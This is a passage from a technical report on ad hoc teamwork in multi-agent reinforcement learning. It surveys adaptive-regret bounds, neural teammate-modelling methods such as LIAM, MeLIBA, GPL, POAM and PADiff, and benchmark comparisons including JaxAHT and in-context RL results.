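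Leading takes longer if the teammate learns from the whole history. In "fictitious play", a player counts its partner's past choices and responds as if the partner will keep choosing in the same proportions. The second cook would move only when the agent had used the large pot in more than 37.5% of all rounds. After 50 rounds at the small pot, the agent would have to spend 31 rounds alone at the large one, and after 500 rounds it would have to spend 301. If the agent gave up sooner, it would wrongly conclude that the large pot earns nothing.

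Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any agent can reliably learn to cooperate with adaptive partners. In their setting, two players, each with a finite number of actions, repeat the same game forever. The agent knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy, which may depend in any way on the full history of play. They measure how far the agent's long-run average payoff falls short of what it would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, given how the partner would have reacted. This shortfall is called adaptive regret.

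An unforgiving partner makes some regret unavoidable. One partner might cooperate only while the agent plays action 1, and another only while it plays action 2. Either partner switches permanently to a safe action after seeing a single wrong action. With a payoff of 2 for cooperation and 1 for the safe action, the agent can do no better than guess which partner it has, for an expected payoff of 1.5.

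Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only "open-ended" partners, which always forgive. If the agent commits to one action for good, it eventually earns the same average payoff whatever happened before. Fictitious play meets this condition in fully cooperative games. Even so, they prove that for any number of actions N of at least 3, there is a game with payoffs from 0 to 1 in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner that leaves it with an adaptive regret of at least

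½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be any positive number below (N − 2)/N. With ten actions, the bound can be arbitrarily close to 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof uses a game with N actions in which both players score 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner cooperates only on the action the agent was least likely to choose. If the agent never stops switching, the partner predicts how long it will stay with each action and plays at random for slightly longer. The agent would score 1 with any action if it persisted, but it almost always switches too soon and scores about 1/N. For algorithms that might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments.

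This rules out a guarantee that covers every forgiving partner, but an agent may still do well with most of them. The partner in the proof is built to defeat one algorithm and doesn't try to increase the team's reward, as a teammate with a common objective would. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent must fail with the cook who uses fictitious play. For some algorithms, the partner's strategy might be impossible for a computer to carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

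Earlier algorithms have guarantees only if the agent can judge an action within a period that stays fixed or grows slowly. Fictitious play violates this condition. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts rationally, so that its strategy is a best response to some plausible belief about the agent. Playing at random until the agent gives up would be hard to justify as such a response.

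## How do neural networks infer a teammate without a list of types?

Most of the methods so far need a list, either of types written by a designer or of models learned from past teams. A neural network can instead learn which information about a teammate to keep. In the usual design, an encoder network reads the interaction history and outputs a teammate embedding, a vector that summarises how the teammate behaves. A policy network takes this vector and the agent's current view of the task, and chooses an action. The encoder is usually recurrent, meaning that it reads one time step at a time and keeps a running memory, so the embedding changes as evidence arrives.

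The designer still has to supply teammates to train with, but usually doesn't have to label them or describe how they choose their actions.

An encoder trained on reward alone learns slowly, because a good or bad result may come many steps after the behaviour that explains it. Most methods therefore add a decoder, a network that predicts something about the teammate from the embedding. If the embedding leaves out how the teammate behaves, the predictions will be poor, and training adjusts the encoder to improve them. Methods differ mainly in what the decoder predicts and in what the agent must observe during training and in use.

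Training of this kind approximates Bayesian inference. Suppose half the training teammates in the junction example are type L and half are type R. In training episodes that begin left, left, right, the teammate goes left next 63.5% of the time. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave the actual move. Over those episodes, the average loss is 0.693 if the decoder always gives left a probability of 0.5, 0.729 if it always gives 0.8, and 0.656, the minimum, if it gives 0.635. That is also the expected policy that Bayes' rule gives when the training mix is the prior. The network can learn this answer from examples without any description of the two types. It will also output a prediction for a teammate unlike any in training, but that prediction may be badly wrong.

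### LIAM: reconstructing the teammate's side

An agent with a limited view may often lose sight of its teammate. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling) for this situation. Its encoder reads only the ad hoc agent's own observations and past actions. From the resulting embedding zₜ, the decoder has to reconstruct what the teammate is observing and doing at that moment. Over an episode of H steps, the loss is

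(1/H) × sum over t of [(ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ | zₜ)]

Here oₜ is the teammate's observation, ôₜ is the decoder's reconstruction of it, and p(aₜ | zₜ) is the probability the decoder assigns to the teammate's actual action.

The designer therefore needs records of the teammates' observations and actions during training, but can then discard the decoder, because the trained agent needs only its own view. The policy learns alongside the encoder and decoder through A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's errors do not change the encoder, so the embedding depends only on the reconstruction task.

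In double speaker-listener, one of the test tasks, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, but the ad hoc agent doesn't know in advance which code its partner uses. In one episode, the agent's own colour was red, and the decoder initially gave red, blue and green values of about 0.3 each, close to the average over the three possibilities. By step 7 blue had the highest value, and the agent set off towards the blue landmark. Meanwhile, it had been sending various messages and observing its partner's reactions, and after step 10 it turned towards the red landmark. Across episodes, the decoder identified both the partner's action and the agent's own colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

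Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with two reference agents. One could see the teammates' observations and actions even during play, so its returns give a rough upper limit. The other had a recurrent policy but no decoder. LIAM's returns were closer to the upper limit than to the second agent's returns in all three tasks: double speaker-listener, level-based foraging with a view of four squares in each direction, and a competitive game in which the agent was the prey.

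Another baseline learned to identify which of the ten training policies it was facing. It nearly matched LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the policies used clearly different messages. It did worse in the other tasks, where it could not distinguish the policies. Even a correct identification would not give a forager the position of a teammate it cannot see, which LIAM's embedding has to represent.

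In the double speaker-listener environment, LIAM's returns were significantly lower when the decoder reconstructed only the teammate's observations or only the teammate's actions, rather than both. Returns were lowest when the decoder instead reconstructed the agent's own next observation and action. LIAM's advantage therefore depends on having the teammates' observations and actions during training.

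The method also requires that the teammate's actions affect what the agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder has no evidence about the teammate and can only learn an average over the training teammates. In each task, Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM with the same ten policies it had trained with, so their results show that it can respond to familiar teammates from limited information, but don't show that it can cooperate with unfamiliar ones.

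### MeLIBA: a belief that the agent acts to improve

An agent that is unsure about its teammate should sometimes act differently from one that is certain. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), which makes this uncertainty an explicit input to the policy. MeLIBA's encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the embedding.

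The embedding consists of a "character", which stays the same throughout an episode, and a "mental state", which can change at each step. If a teammate cooperates only after its partner has cooperated twice in a row, this rule belongs to its character and the current count belongs to its mental state.

MeLIBA's decoder has to predict all of the teammate's remaining actions in the episode. Training maximises, at each step t,

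average log-probability of the future actions − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The belief at step t is qₜ, and KL measures how far it has moved from the previous belief. This penalty discourages the encoder from changing its belief unless the change improves its predictions, so the previous belief acts as a prior.

Predicting a long sequence requires more information than predicting one action. As the junction example showed, the expected policy is enough to predict the next move but not two moves in a row, so the embedding also has to represent how likely each type is.

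In both training and use, the agent sees the full state and everyone's past actions. Training also uses the teammate's later actions, which are available once an episode has been recorded.

The policy learns by reinforcement learning over many episodes, each with a teammate drawn at random, and is trained to maximize the total return from the first step onwards. An early action that reveals the teammate's character is therefore more valuable because it allows better choices later. In the example of the two jobs, HBA searched ahead to calculate the value of waiting for one more move, whereas MeLIBA can learn to wait by trial and error.

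Zintgraf and colleagues first tested this in 13 rounds of Chicken, a competitive game. If both players swerve, each gets 1 point, and if neither does, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. The opponent swerved only after the agent had swerved a set number of times in a row, either one, two or three, and the agent didn't know the number.

The best strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its rule. The agent scores 1 in that round, whereas an agent that already knew the rule could have gone straight and scored 8. After that, the agent can swerve just often enough to make the opponent swerve, and go straight in the round when it does. If the agent goes straight too early, the cars crash and the count of swerves starts again.

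MeLIBA learned this strategy. The lasting part of its embedding separated the three opponents within a step or two, and the changing part tracked the number of swerves. A version with only the lasting part did worse, and LIOM, an earlier method by Papoudakis and Albrecht, did much worse still. LIOM's policy receives only a random sample from the belief, so it has no information about how certain the belief is.

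These refinements made no difference in the cooperative test, Treasure Hunt. Two agents collected coloured coins on a ten-by-ten grid and carried them to the matching bank. Two of the three possible teammates collected only one colour, and the other alternated between colours. The ad hoc agent earned the most by focusing on coins its teammate would leave.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 |
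| MeLIBA with only the lasting part | 10.0 |
| LIOM | 10.2 |
| RL², a recurrent policy with no decoder | 7.7 |
| One fixed policy for all teammates | 1.3 |

The three methods that predicted the teammate's actions beat RL² here, so prediction clearly helped. Giving the policy a full belief instead of a sample did not clearly help. In Chicken, RL² learned the best strategy as quickly as MeLIBA did, so neither test shows that an agent needs both a decoder and an explicit belief.

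LIAM and MeLIBA remain the standard neural methods for modelling teammates in *JaxAHT*, although its comparison with plain reinforcement learning gave mixed results.

### GPL: teams that change size

A network that expects two teammates has no place to enter the observations of a third. Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), which Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, introduced, allows teammates to join and leave during a task. It combines three components:

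- A recurrent network computes an embedding for each agent.
- A graph network predicts each teammate's next action. It treats the agents as connected points and applies the same small networks to every agent and every connection, so it works for any number of them.
- A joint action value Q estimates the return if every agent, including the ad hoc agent, takes a particular action.

The joint action value alone can't tell the agent what to do, because the agent doesn't choose its teammates' actions. GPL therefore averages Q over what the teammates might do:

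Q̄(s, a) = sum over b of q(b | s) × Q(s, a, b)

Here s is the state, a is the action the ad hoc agent is considering, and b is a list with one action for each teammate. The graph network predicts the probability of that list, q(b | s), by multiplying its predictions for the individual teammates. In the Q-learning version, the agent takes the action with the highest Q̄.

In the first kitchen, the joint action values are the numbers in the table of returns. If GPL predicts that the teammate will carry onions with probability 0.6, then carrying onions is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, while fetching plates is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent fetches plates. If new evidence lowers that probability to 0.5, the agent carries onions instead. The joint action values stay the same, so the agent doesn't have to relearn them when its prediction changes.

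The sum has too many terms for large teams. With nine teammates and five actions each, there are almost two million possible lists for every action that the agent considers. GPL makes the calculation manageable by assuming that Q is a sum of contributions from single agents and pairs of agents:

Q(s, a, b) = Q₀(a) + sum over j of [Qⱼ(bⱼ) + Q₀ⱼ(a, bⱼ)] + sum over pairs j, k of Qⱼₖ(bⱼ, bₖ)

Agent 0 is the ad hoc agent, and bⱼ is teammate j's action. Every term also depends on the state and on the embeddings, which this formula leaves out for brevity. Averaging it over the predictions gives

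Q̄(s, a) = Q₀(a) + sum over j and bⱼ of qⱼ(bⱼ) × [Qⱼ(bⱼ) + Q₀ⱼ(a, bⱼ)] + sum over pairs j, k and their actions of qⱼ(bⱼ) × qₖ(bₖ) × Qⱼₖ(bⱼ, bₖ)

For nine teammates, this requires 991 terms instead of almost two million. A new teammate adds more terms of the same kind. However, the formula cannot represent a payoff that depends on three agents acting together, such as the reward for lifting a box that takes three robots to lift. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may reduce returns in some tasks.

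Only Q₀(a) and Q₀ⱼ(a, bⱼ) depend on the agent's own action, so they alone determine which action is best. The other terms help during training because they let GPL attribute a reward to the teammate whose action earned it, rather than to whatever the ad hoc agent was doing at the time.

Training adjusts two sets of networks using the same recorded play. The graph network learns to give high probability to the teammates' actual actions. In the Q-learning version, training moves the joint action value for the actions taken towards r + γ × max over a′ of Q̄(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. GPL requires access to the full state and its teammates' past actions, both in training and in use.

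Rahman and colleagues trained GPL in teams of up to three agents and tested it in teams of up to five. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must surround a prey together, and a hunter that approaches alone loses points. In FortAttack, the agent helps defend a fort against attackers who can shoot. The table shows average test returns over eight training runs. "SPI" is a version of GPL that chooses actions partly at random, favouring those with higher values.

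| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, SPI version | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL, Q-learning version | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network, predictions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary network, predictions as extra input | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Ordinary network, no predictions | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |

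Whether predictions help depends on how the agent uses them. Feeding them to the network as extra inputs greatly improved returns in Wolfpack with a graph network but lowered returns in three other cases. Using the predictions as weights in the average gave the best results in every task. In foraging, however, much of GPL's advantage over the ordinary networks came from the graph network, which had a return of 2.07 without any predictions.

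In FortAttack, GPL also learned from its teammates' actions. The same networks compute the pair terms for all agents, so when another defender shot an attacker, the estimated value of the agent's own shots rose too. Agents trained with the other methods had to hit an attacker themselves before they could learn the value of shooting, which is difficult for an untrained agent facing trained opponents. During training, GPL's return was strongly correlated (0.85) with its estimated value of a defender shooting an attacker within range.

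The test teams were larger than the training teams, but their members came from the same set of types, so the experiments tested GPL on new team sizes more than on new behaviour.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) extended GPL to agents that see only part of the state and compared several ways of estimating the rest. Autoencoders, which compress the history and learn to reconstruct information from the compressed version, earned the highest returns and handled different team sizes and new teammates better. Particle methods, which keep many guesses about the hidden state, were better at representing whether there were teammates outside the agent's view. They still earned lower returns because they represented the state and the teammates' actions less accurately.

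### ODITS and POAM

LIAM's decoder has to reconstruct the teammate's observations and actions, including any details that don't affect the task. *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces ODITS, which instead trains an embedding to help predict the team's return. In training, one encoder takes the full state and the teammates' actions and summarises them as a "teamwork situation". A second encoder takes only the ad hoc agent's latest observations, action and reward, and learns to produce a summary with the same information.

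After training, the agent uses only the second encoder and a network that scores its own actions. Gu and colleagues designed the prediction of the team's return so that it never falls when the score of the agent's action rises, so the action with the highest score also has the highest predicted return for the team. They trained the agent with a small set of teammates and report that it outperformed several type-based methods when paired with new teammates.

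A designer may also control several members of a team. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) use a small game in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* to show why copying one good ad hoc agent is not enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. The uncontrolled players choose 1 with probability 1/3.

If the designer controls one player, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that player does. If the designer controls two players and gives both the same policy, and they randomize independently, the team's best chance of winning is still 4/9. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third player chooses 0, which has probability 2/3.

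The POAM method uses an encoder and decoder much like LIAM's. Each controlled agent encodes its own observations and actions, and in training its decoder reconstructs the observations and actions of all its teammates, including the other controlled agents. All the controlled agents share networks, so they can take different roles only if their observations or histories differ.

POAM also uses the uncontrolled teammates' experience to learn to estimate how valuable situations are. This is useful early in training because these teammates already play well. POAM does not use their experience to update the policy, since that update is unreliable with data from other policies.

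Wang and colleagues generated teammates with five multi-agent learning algorithms and checked that teams from separate training runs had incompatible conventions. In simple movement tasks and the video game StarCraft II, POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the baselines, and it generalised better to unseen teammates.

### RecBayes: recognising a team without seeing its actions

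LIAM, ODITS and POAM all need privileged records in training. In *RecBayes*, the agent never sees the full state or its teammates' actions, even in training. However, the method does return to using a list, in this case of known combinations of team and task. For each combination, the agent learns a policy by reinforcement learning and stores its own observations and actions, labelled with that combination. A recurrent network then learns to predict the label from the history so far.

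In use, this network gives each combination k a probability p(k), and the agent draws its action from a weighted mixture of the learned policies:

π(a) = sum over k of p(k) × πₖ(a)

The mixture can be a poor choice while the agent is uncertain. In the two-job example, the learned policies would be "always job A" and "always job B". Mixing them with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33 earns 10 × (0.67² + 0.33²) = 5.58 on average, less than the 6.70 from choosing job A.

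The researchers tested RecBayes in level-based foraging and a predator-prey game, on grids with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only the five-by-five area around it. Each team followed one of three strategies, such as heading for the closest target. In most tasks, each team member had to approach the target from an assigned side. In each trial, the agent replaced a random team member and stayed until the team completed the task.

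The table shows the average number of steps to completion on the ten-by-ten grids for the version whose policies use DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The "informed" agent used the same algorithm but knew the team and task from the start. The score runs from 0 for an agent acting at random to 1 for the original teammate.

| What the agent had to identify | Original teammate | Informed agent | RecBayes | Random agent | RecBayes score |
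|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: the task | 9.3 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 411.8 | 0.94 |
| Foraging: the team | 11.5 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230.2 | 0.93 |
| Predator-prey: the task | 12.1 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 | 0.89 |
| Predator-prey: the team | 42.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 | 1.10 |

The researchers call any score above 0.90 near-optimal, and this version met that standard in 11 of 12 settings. But a random agent is so slow that a team can score high despite a large delay. In the first row, the team took more than three and a half times as long with RecBayes as with its original member and still scored 0.94. Part of this delay came from weaker policies, since even the informed agent took more than twice as long as the original teammate.

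Not knowing the task at the start slowed RecBayes in predator-prey, where it took 59.4 steps and the informed agent took 16.3. The network eventually identified the correct team and task in every setting, and it recognised tasks more easily than teams. The researchers suggest that mistakes about the task do more harm than mistakes about the team. In these experiments, for instance, an agent that misjudges the task may approach from a side assigned to another agent.

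The experiments did not compare the method with any other ad hoc teamwork method, and the agent already knew every team and task. They therefore show that an agent can recognise known partners from very limited information, but not how well it would work with unfamiliar ones.

### PADiff: keeping several ways to cooperate

A footballer with the ball may be able to shoot or pass to either of two teammates. In *PADiff*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to settle on one of these options, which then fails with teammates who expect another. Their agent uses a diffusion policy, adapted from the models that generate images. In training, the researchers gradually randomise actions from recorded play over a series of steps, and a network learns to reverse each step. During play, the agent starts with a random action and applies the network repeatedly to produce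 the action it takes. Different starting actions can lead to different choices in the same situation.

An encoder summarises the recent states as an embedding, which adjusts the diffusion network's calculations at every step. During training, two other networks use the diffusion network's internal features to predict the team's future reward and a future state of the game. Learning to make these predictions helps the features represent where the teammates are heading. After training, the agent doesn't need the two prediction networks, but it does need to see the full state.

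Chan and colleagues generated four populations of teammates that differed in how they valued situations. They used three populations to collect training data and held out the fourth for testing, whereas the RecBayes experiments did not use held-out teammates. Chan and colleagues divided the fourth population's 12 policies into groups of four and eight and averaged the returns over 50 trials.

| Task and size of test group | PADiff | Best rival | LIAM | PADiff's gain over best rival |
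|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 9.5% |
| Predator-prey, 8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 9.3% |
| Foraging, 4 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.000 | 62.5% |
| Foraging, 8 | 0.117 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 80.0% |
| Overcooked, 4 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 37.5% |
| Overcooked, 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 12.7% |

PADiff had the highest return in every test, with an average gain of 35.25%. The average gain is about 17% without the two foraging tests, where returns were so low that a small improvement was a large percentage gain.

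LIAM and ODITS did poorly with these held-out teammates. CQL, a general method that learns from recorded data without modeling teammates, beat both in all the predator-prey and Overcooked tests.

When Chan and colleagues gave PADiff the same predator-prey state 1,000 times, its choices clustered around several actions. That variety helps only if the agent picks the option that suits its teammate. In the first kitchen, with a teammate who carries onions, an agent that chooses between the two jobs at random earns 6 on average, while one that always fetches plates earns 10.

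The other results also suggest that PADiff's advantage did not come from diffusion alone. Two simpler diffusion policies earned less than PADiff in every test, and less than CQL in two of the three tasks. Removing either the reward prediction or the future-state prediction substantially reduced PADiff's returns. Chan and colleagues did not test a non-diffusion policy with the same two predictions, which would have shown how much diffusion contributed.

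## Does explicit teammate modelling improve results?

An agent can adapt to a teammate without any component that describes the teammate, and researchers disagree about whether adding one is worthwhile.

One view is that an agent needs an explicit model of its teammate, such as a posterior over teammate types or an encoder trained to predict the teammate's behaviour. Predicting the teammate's moves gives the agent feedback sooner than the reward does, and an agent that plans ahead needs these predictions anyway.

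The other view is that a network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning with varied teammates, is enough. If knowing something about the teammate raises the return, training will favour networks that remember it. A separate prediction objective may only make the network remember details that don't affect its decisions.

The experiments described so far cannot settle this, because each group of researchers chose its own teammates, training budget and tuning.

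### Where the training teammates come from

Both approaches need varied teammates to train with, and researchers usually generate them by reinforcement learning. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains several teams from different random starting points and saves copies of them at various stages of training, so the agent practises with both beginners and experts. However, these teammates learn only the conventions that ordinary training tends to produce.

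CoMeDi finds other conventions by training teammates one at a time and rewarding each for playing well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier ones. That reward alone can encourage sabotage, since a cook could earn it by blocking the pot whenever its partner does something unfamiliar. CoMeDi therefore also puts the new teammate in situations where conventions have partly clashed and rewards it for cooperating from there.

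*ROTATE* (2025) introduced a method that alternates between training the agent and generating a new teammate that exposes the agent's weaknesses. The method aims for teammates with high "regret", the gap between the reward a best response would get with them and the reward the agent gets now.

*JaxAHT* compares these and several other methods with equal training budgets. No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. FCP did surprisingly well for a simple method whose limits had motivated many of the later ones. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of computation less strictly.

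### A comparison with equal tuning

The same study tested whether explicit modelling helps by comparing LIAM and MeLIBA, the two encoder-decoder methods described earlier, with plain Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. All three used the same kind of recurrent network, so the PPO agent also had a memory, and any advantage of LIAM or MeLIBA had to come from the explicit model.

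The five tasks were level-based foraging on 7-by-7 and 12-by-12 grids, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks. The held-out teammates included hand-written programs and agents trained by several reinforcement learning methods. Foraging and Overcooked also had teammates based on recorded human play. One foraging program approaches an item only once its partner is standing beside that item. In Overcooked, one program handles only onions, another handles plates and deliveries, and a third does the whole job.

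For each method and task, the developers tried up to 140 combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They kept the combination that did best with a separate set of validation teammates, so they did not tune any method on the final test teammates. Each agent then trained with either FCP or CoMeDi teammates for 30 million time steps, or 60 million in Coordination Ring. They ran the benchmark with five random seeds and divided each return by the estimated best-response return for that teammate.

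In foraging, PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA performed about equally well on both grids. In Mini Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA earned markedly lower returns than PPO. In Overcooked, MeLIBA clearly beat both LIAM and PPO, and LIAM also beat PPO in Cramped Room.

In the main text, the developers report that MeLIBA performed best in Overcooked with both training populations, but a figure caption links the benefit of modelling to the more diverse CoMeDi population. The gain with CoMeDi teammates is therefore better supported than the gain with the other population.

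They attribute the pattern to roles. In Overcooked, a cook should do whichever job its partner is not doing, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. They suggest that such different responses are hard for a network to represent without a summary of the teammate. Where an ordinary recurrent network can already retain the information it needs, an extra objective adds nothing and may interfere with learning to earn reward.

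This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not vary the roles within one task, and Overcooked differs from foraging and Hanabi in many other ways. In the developers' cross-play tests, teammates in all three games generally did better with a partner trained specifically for them. Different teammates therefore call for different responses in all three games, although the responses may differ more in Overcooked.

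### How underestimated best responses distort scores

The scores in this comparison depend on estimates of the best return possible with each teammate. The *JaxAHT* developers divided each agent's return by this best-response estimate, as *ZSC-Eval* (2023) proposed. For some foraging programs, they could write an optimal partner and calculate the best return exactly. For the other teammates, they trained a PPO agent with each one for 10 million steps, tried every trained agent with every teammate, and took the highest return for each teammate.

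The developers think some ad hoc agents exceeded these estimates because training with many partners taught them skills that are hard to learn from one difficult partner.

Underestimating what a perfect partner would earn with a teammate can change which agent appears better. Suppose a perfect partner would earn 100 with either of two teammates, A and B. Agent X earns 80 with A and 40 with B, while agent Y earns 60 with A and 55 with B. The table shows their average scores when the estimate for A is correct but the estimate for B varies.

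| Best-response return used for B | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the true value) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 55 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

X has the higher average score when the estimate for B is right, but Y does when that estimate is too low. Dividing by a smaller number inflates both agents' scores with B, so the difference between those scores counts for more in the average. If the estimates for A and B were too low by the same proportion, both averages would rise but X would still lead. In practice, the estimates are likely to be worst for teammates that are hard to learn with, so these teammates may have too much influence on the average.

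For the final benchmark, the developers raised each estimate to the highest return that any agent had achieved with that teammate. The last row of the table shows this correction, using Y's return of 55 with B. The correction prevents scores above 1, but Y still leads because no agent has come close to the true best response. But errors in these estimates cannot reverse the order of two agents if one earns more than the other with every teammate.

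The same error can affect which training teammates a method chooses. X's true regret with B is 60, but an estimate of 50 makes it look like 10. A method that searches for teammates with high regret could then miss the one X has most to learn from.

### Partner models that emerge from reward alone

If a plain recurrent agent adapts to its partners, its memory may contain a model of them that nobody designed. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues looked for such a model in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025). They trained an ordinary recurrent network with PPO in Overcooked, using only task rewards. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent had an unusual extra action that assigned its partner to one of these two jobs, so it could earn more reward by learning the partner's strengths.

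The researchers then tried to decode the partners' speeds from the agent's memory. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from weighted sums of the numbers in the network. They collected memories from games with 46 partners in five kitchens and compared three agents:

- one that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs;
- one that could assign jobs but had trained with a single partner;
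- one that had trained with varied partners but could not assign their jobs.

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents as evidence arrived. It was highest for the agent with both varied partners and control over jobs, and lowest for the agent without control.

Surprisingly, the single-partner agent came second, even though it had never needed to tell partners apart. Any memory that tracks the game probably contains some information about speed, for example from how quickly the pot fills. The differences between the agents are therefore better evidence of a learned partner model than the accuracy of any one probe.

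A successful probe also does not prove that the agent used the information, but the agent's behaviour suggests it did. With new partners, the agent trained on varied partners delivered more soup than the single-partner agent or a network without memory. It also matched partners more closely to the job they did faster. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to the other job. This agent had practised with such changes, because its partners sometimes switched during training.

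In a further experiment, the agent could see only its own square, its orientation and what it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability. With new partners, agents that had a memory and varied training delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average, against 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The comparison between the first two is more informative, because an agent that sees only one square needs memory just to find its way around the kitchen.

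Partner models did not always emerge. When the researchers made the agent itself faster, it tended to learn a policy that ignored its partner's abilities. Similarly, the cook in the second kitchen described at the start of this report had no reason to predict its teammate.

*JaxAHT* cites these results to explain why explicit models added nothing in foraging and Hanabi. But Mon-Williams and colleagues found their partner models in Overcooked, where *JaxAHT* found that explicit modelling did help. The two findings may differ because of how much control the agents had over their partners. Standard Overcooked has no action that assigns a partner's job, so *JaxAHT*'s agents were closer to the condition in which the probes recovered the least, and a recurrent network may benefit more from an explicit model in that condition.

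Mon-Williams and colleagues did not compare their agents with LIAM, MeLIBA or any other method that models teammates explicitly. They also chose the best of five training runs for each kitchen in the main experiments. Their results show that reward alone can produce a useful partner model, but not how reliably it does so or whether an explicit model would have worked better.

### Long histories without adaptation

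In-context reinforcement learning gives an agent a much longer history to learn from. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads the history of many episodes and chooses the next action. It should improve as the history grows, without any change to its weights. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents can adapt to new teammates.

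They generated 80 teammates with FCP, CoMeDi and two related methods, trained PPO agents from scratch with each one, and recorded how the agents improved. They then trained transformers on these records in three ways. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to predict the recorded agent's next action, so it should learn to reproduce the agent's improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict what the fully trained agent would do. The third method, based on an architecture called AMAGO, uses the same data to learn to maximise the return.

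The test used OvercookedV2, in which agents see only a five-by-five area, recipes change and wrong deliveries lose points. The new teammates were hand-written programs from four families, and they usually acted differently from the training teammates in the same situation. Each evaluation lasted 100 episodes.

| | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
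| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

On average, the trained agents were barely better than random in familiar kitchens and worse than random in new ones. More importantly, their returns did not rise over the 100 episodes, so they were not learning about their teammates.

The averages hide large differences between teammates and kitchens. One family of teammates could make soup almost unaided, so random actions scored 38.8 with it in one kitchen, compared with 40.0 for AD and DPT. With the two least capable families, most results were close to zero. These are raw returns, so a low figure may partly reflect a weak teammate. But in one wide kitchen the trained agents did active harm, averaging −7.9 for AD and −15.9 for DPT, while random actions scored 0. In another wide kitchen they beat random actions, with 5.5 for AD and 9.1 for DPT against 0.2.

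Jing and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Showing AD its teammate's actions raised its average from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones.
- Increasing the history from 500 steps to as many as 10,000 helped in some settings but not enough to change the overall result.
- Larger models brought modest gains, and replacing AD's transformer with a recurrent network made little difference.
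- Training the network to predict its next observation as well made results somewhat steadier with familiar kitchens, but they remained weak in new ones.

The agents did only moderately better with new teammates generated by reinforcement learning, which were more like those in training, and still improved little during play.

So a long memory and 80 varied teammates were not enough here. This does not contradict the findings of Mon-Williams and colleagues, because their agent learned through its own play and met new partners that differed from the old ones only in speed, while the transformers learned from recordings of other agents and then faced teammates of a different kind. Jing and colleagues recommend adding explicit partner inference, but they did not test a method with it.

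### Reusing skills without identifying the teammate

An agent may not need to work out who its teammate is if the state of the task already shows what remains to be done. Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, build on this idea. Their method, GPAT, learns one policy for each past team, as PLASTIC-Policy does, but makes no attempt to match the new team to an old one. At every step, it takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library:

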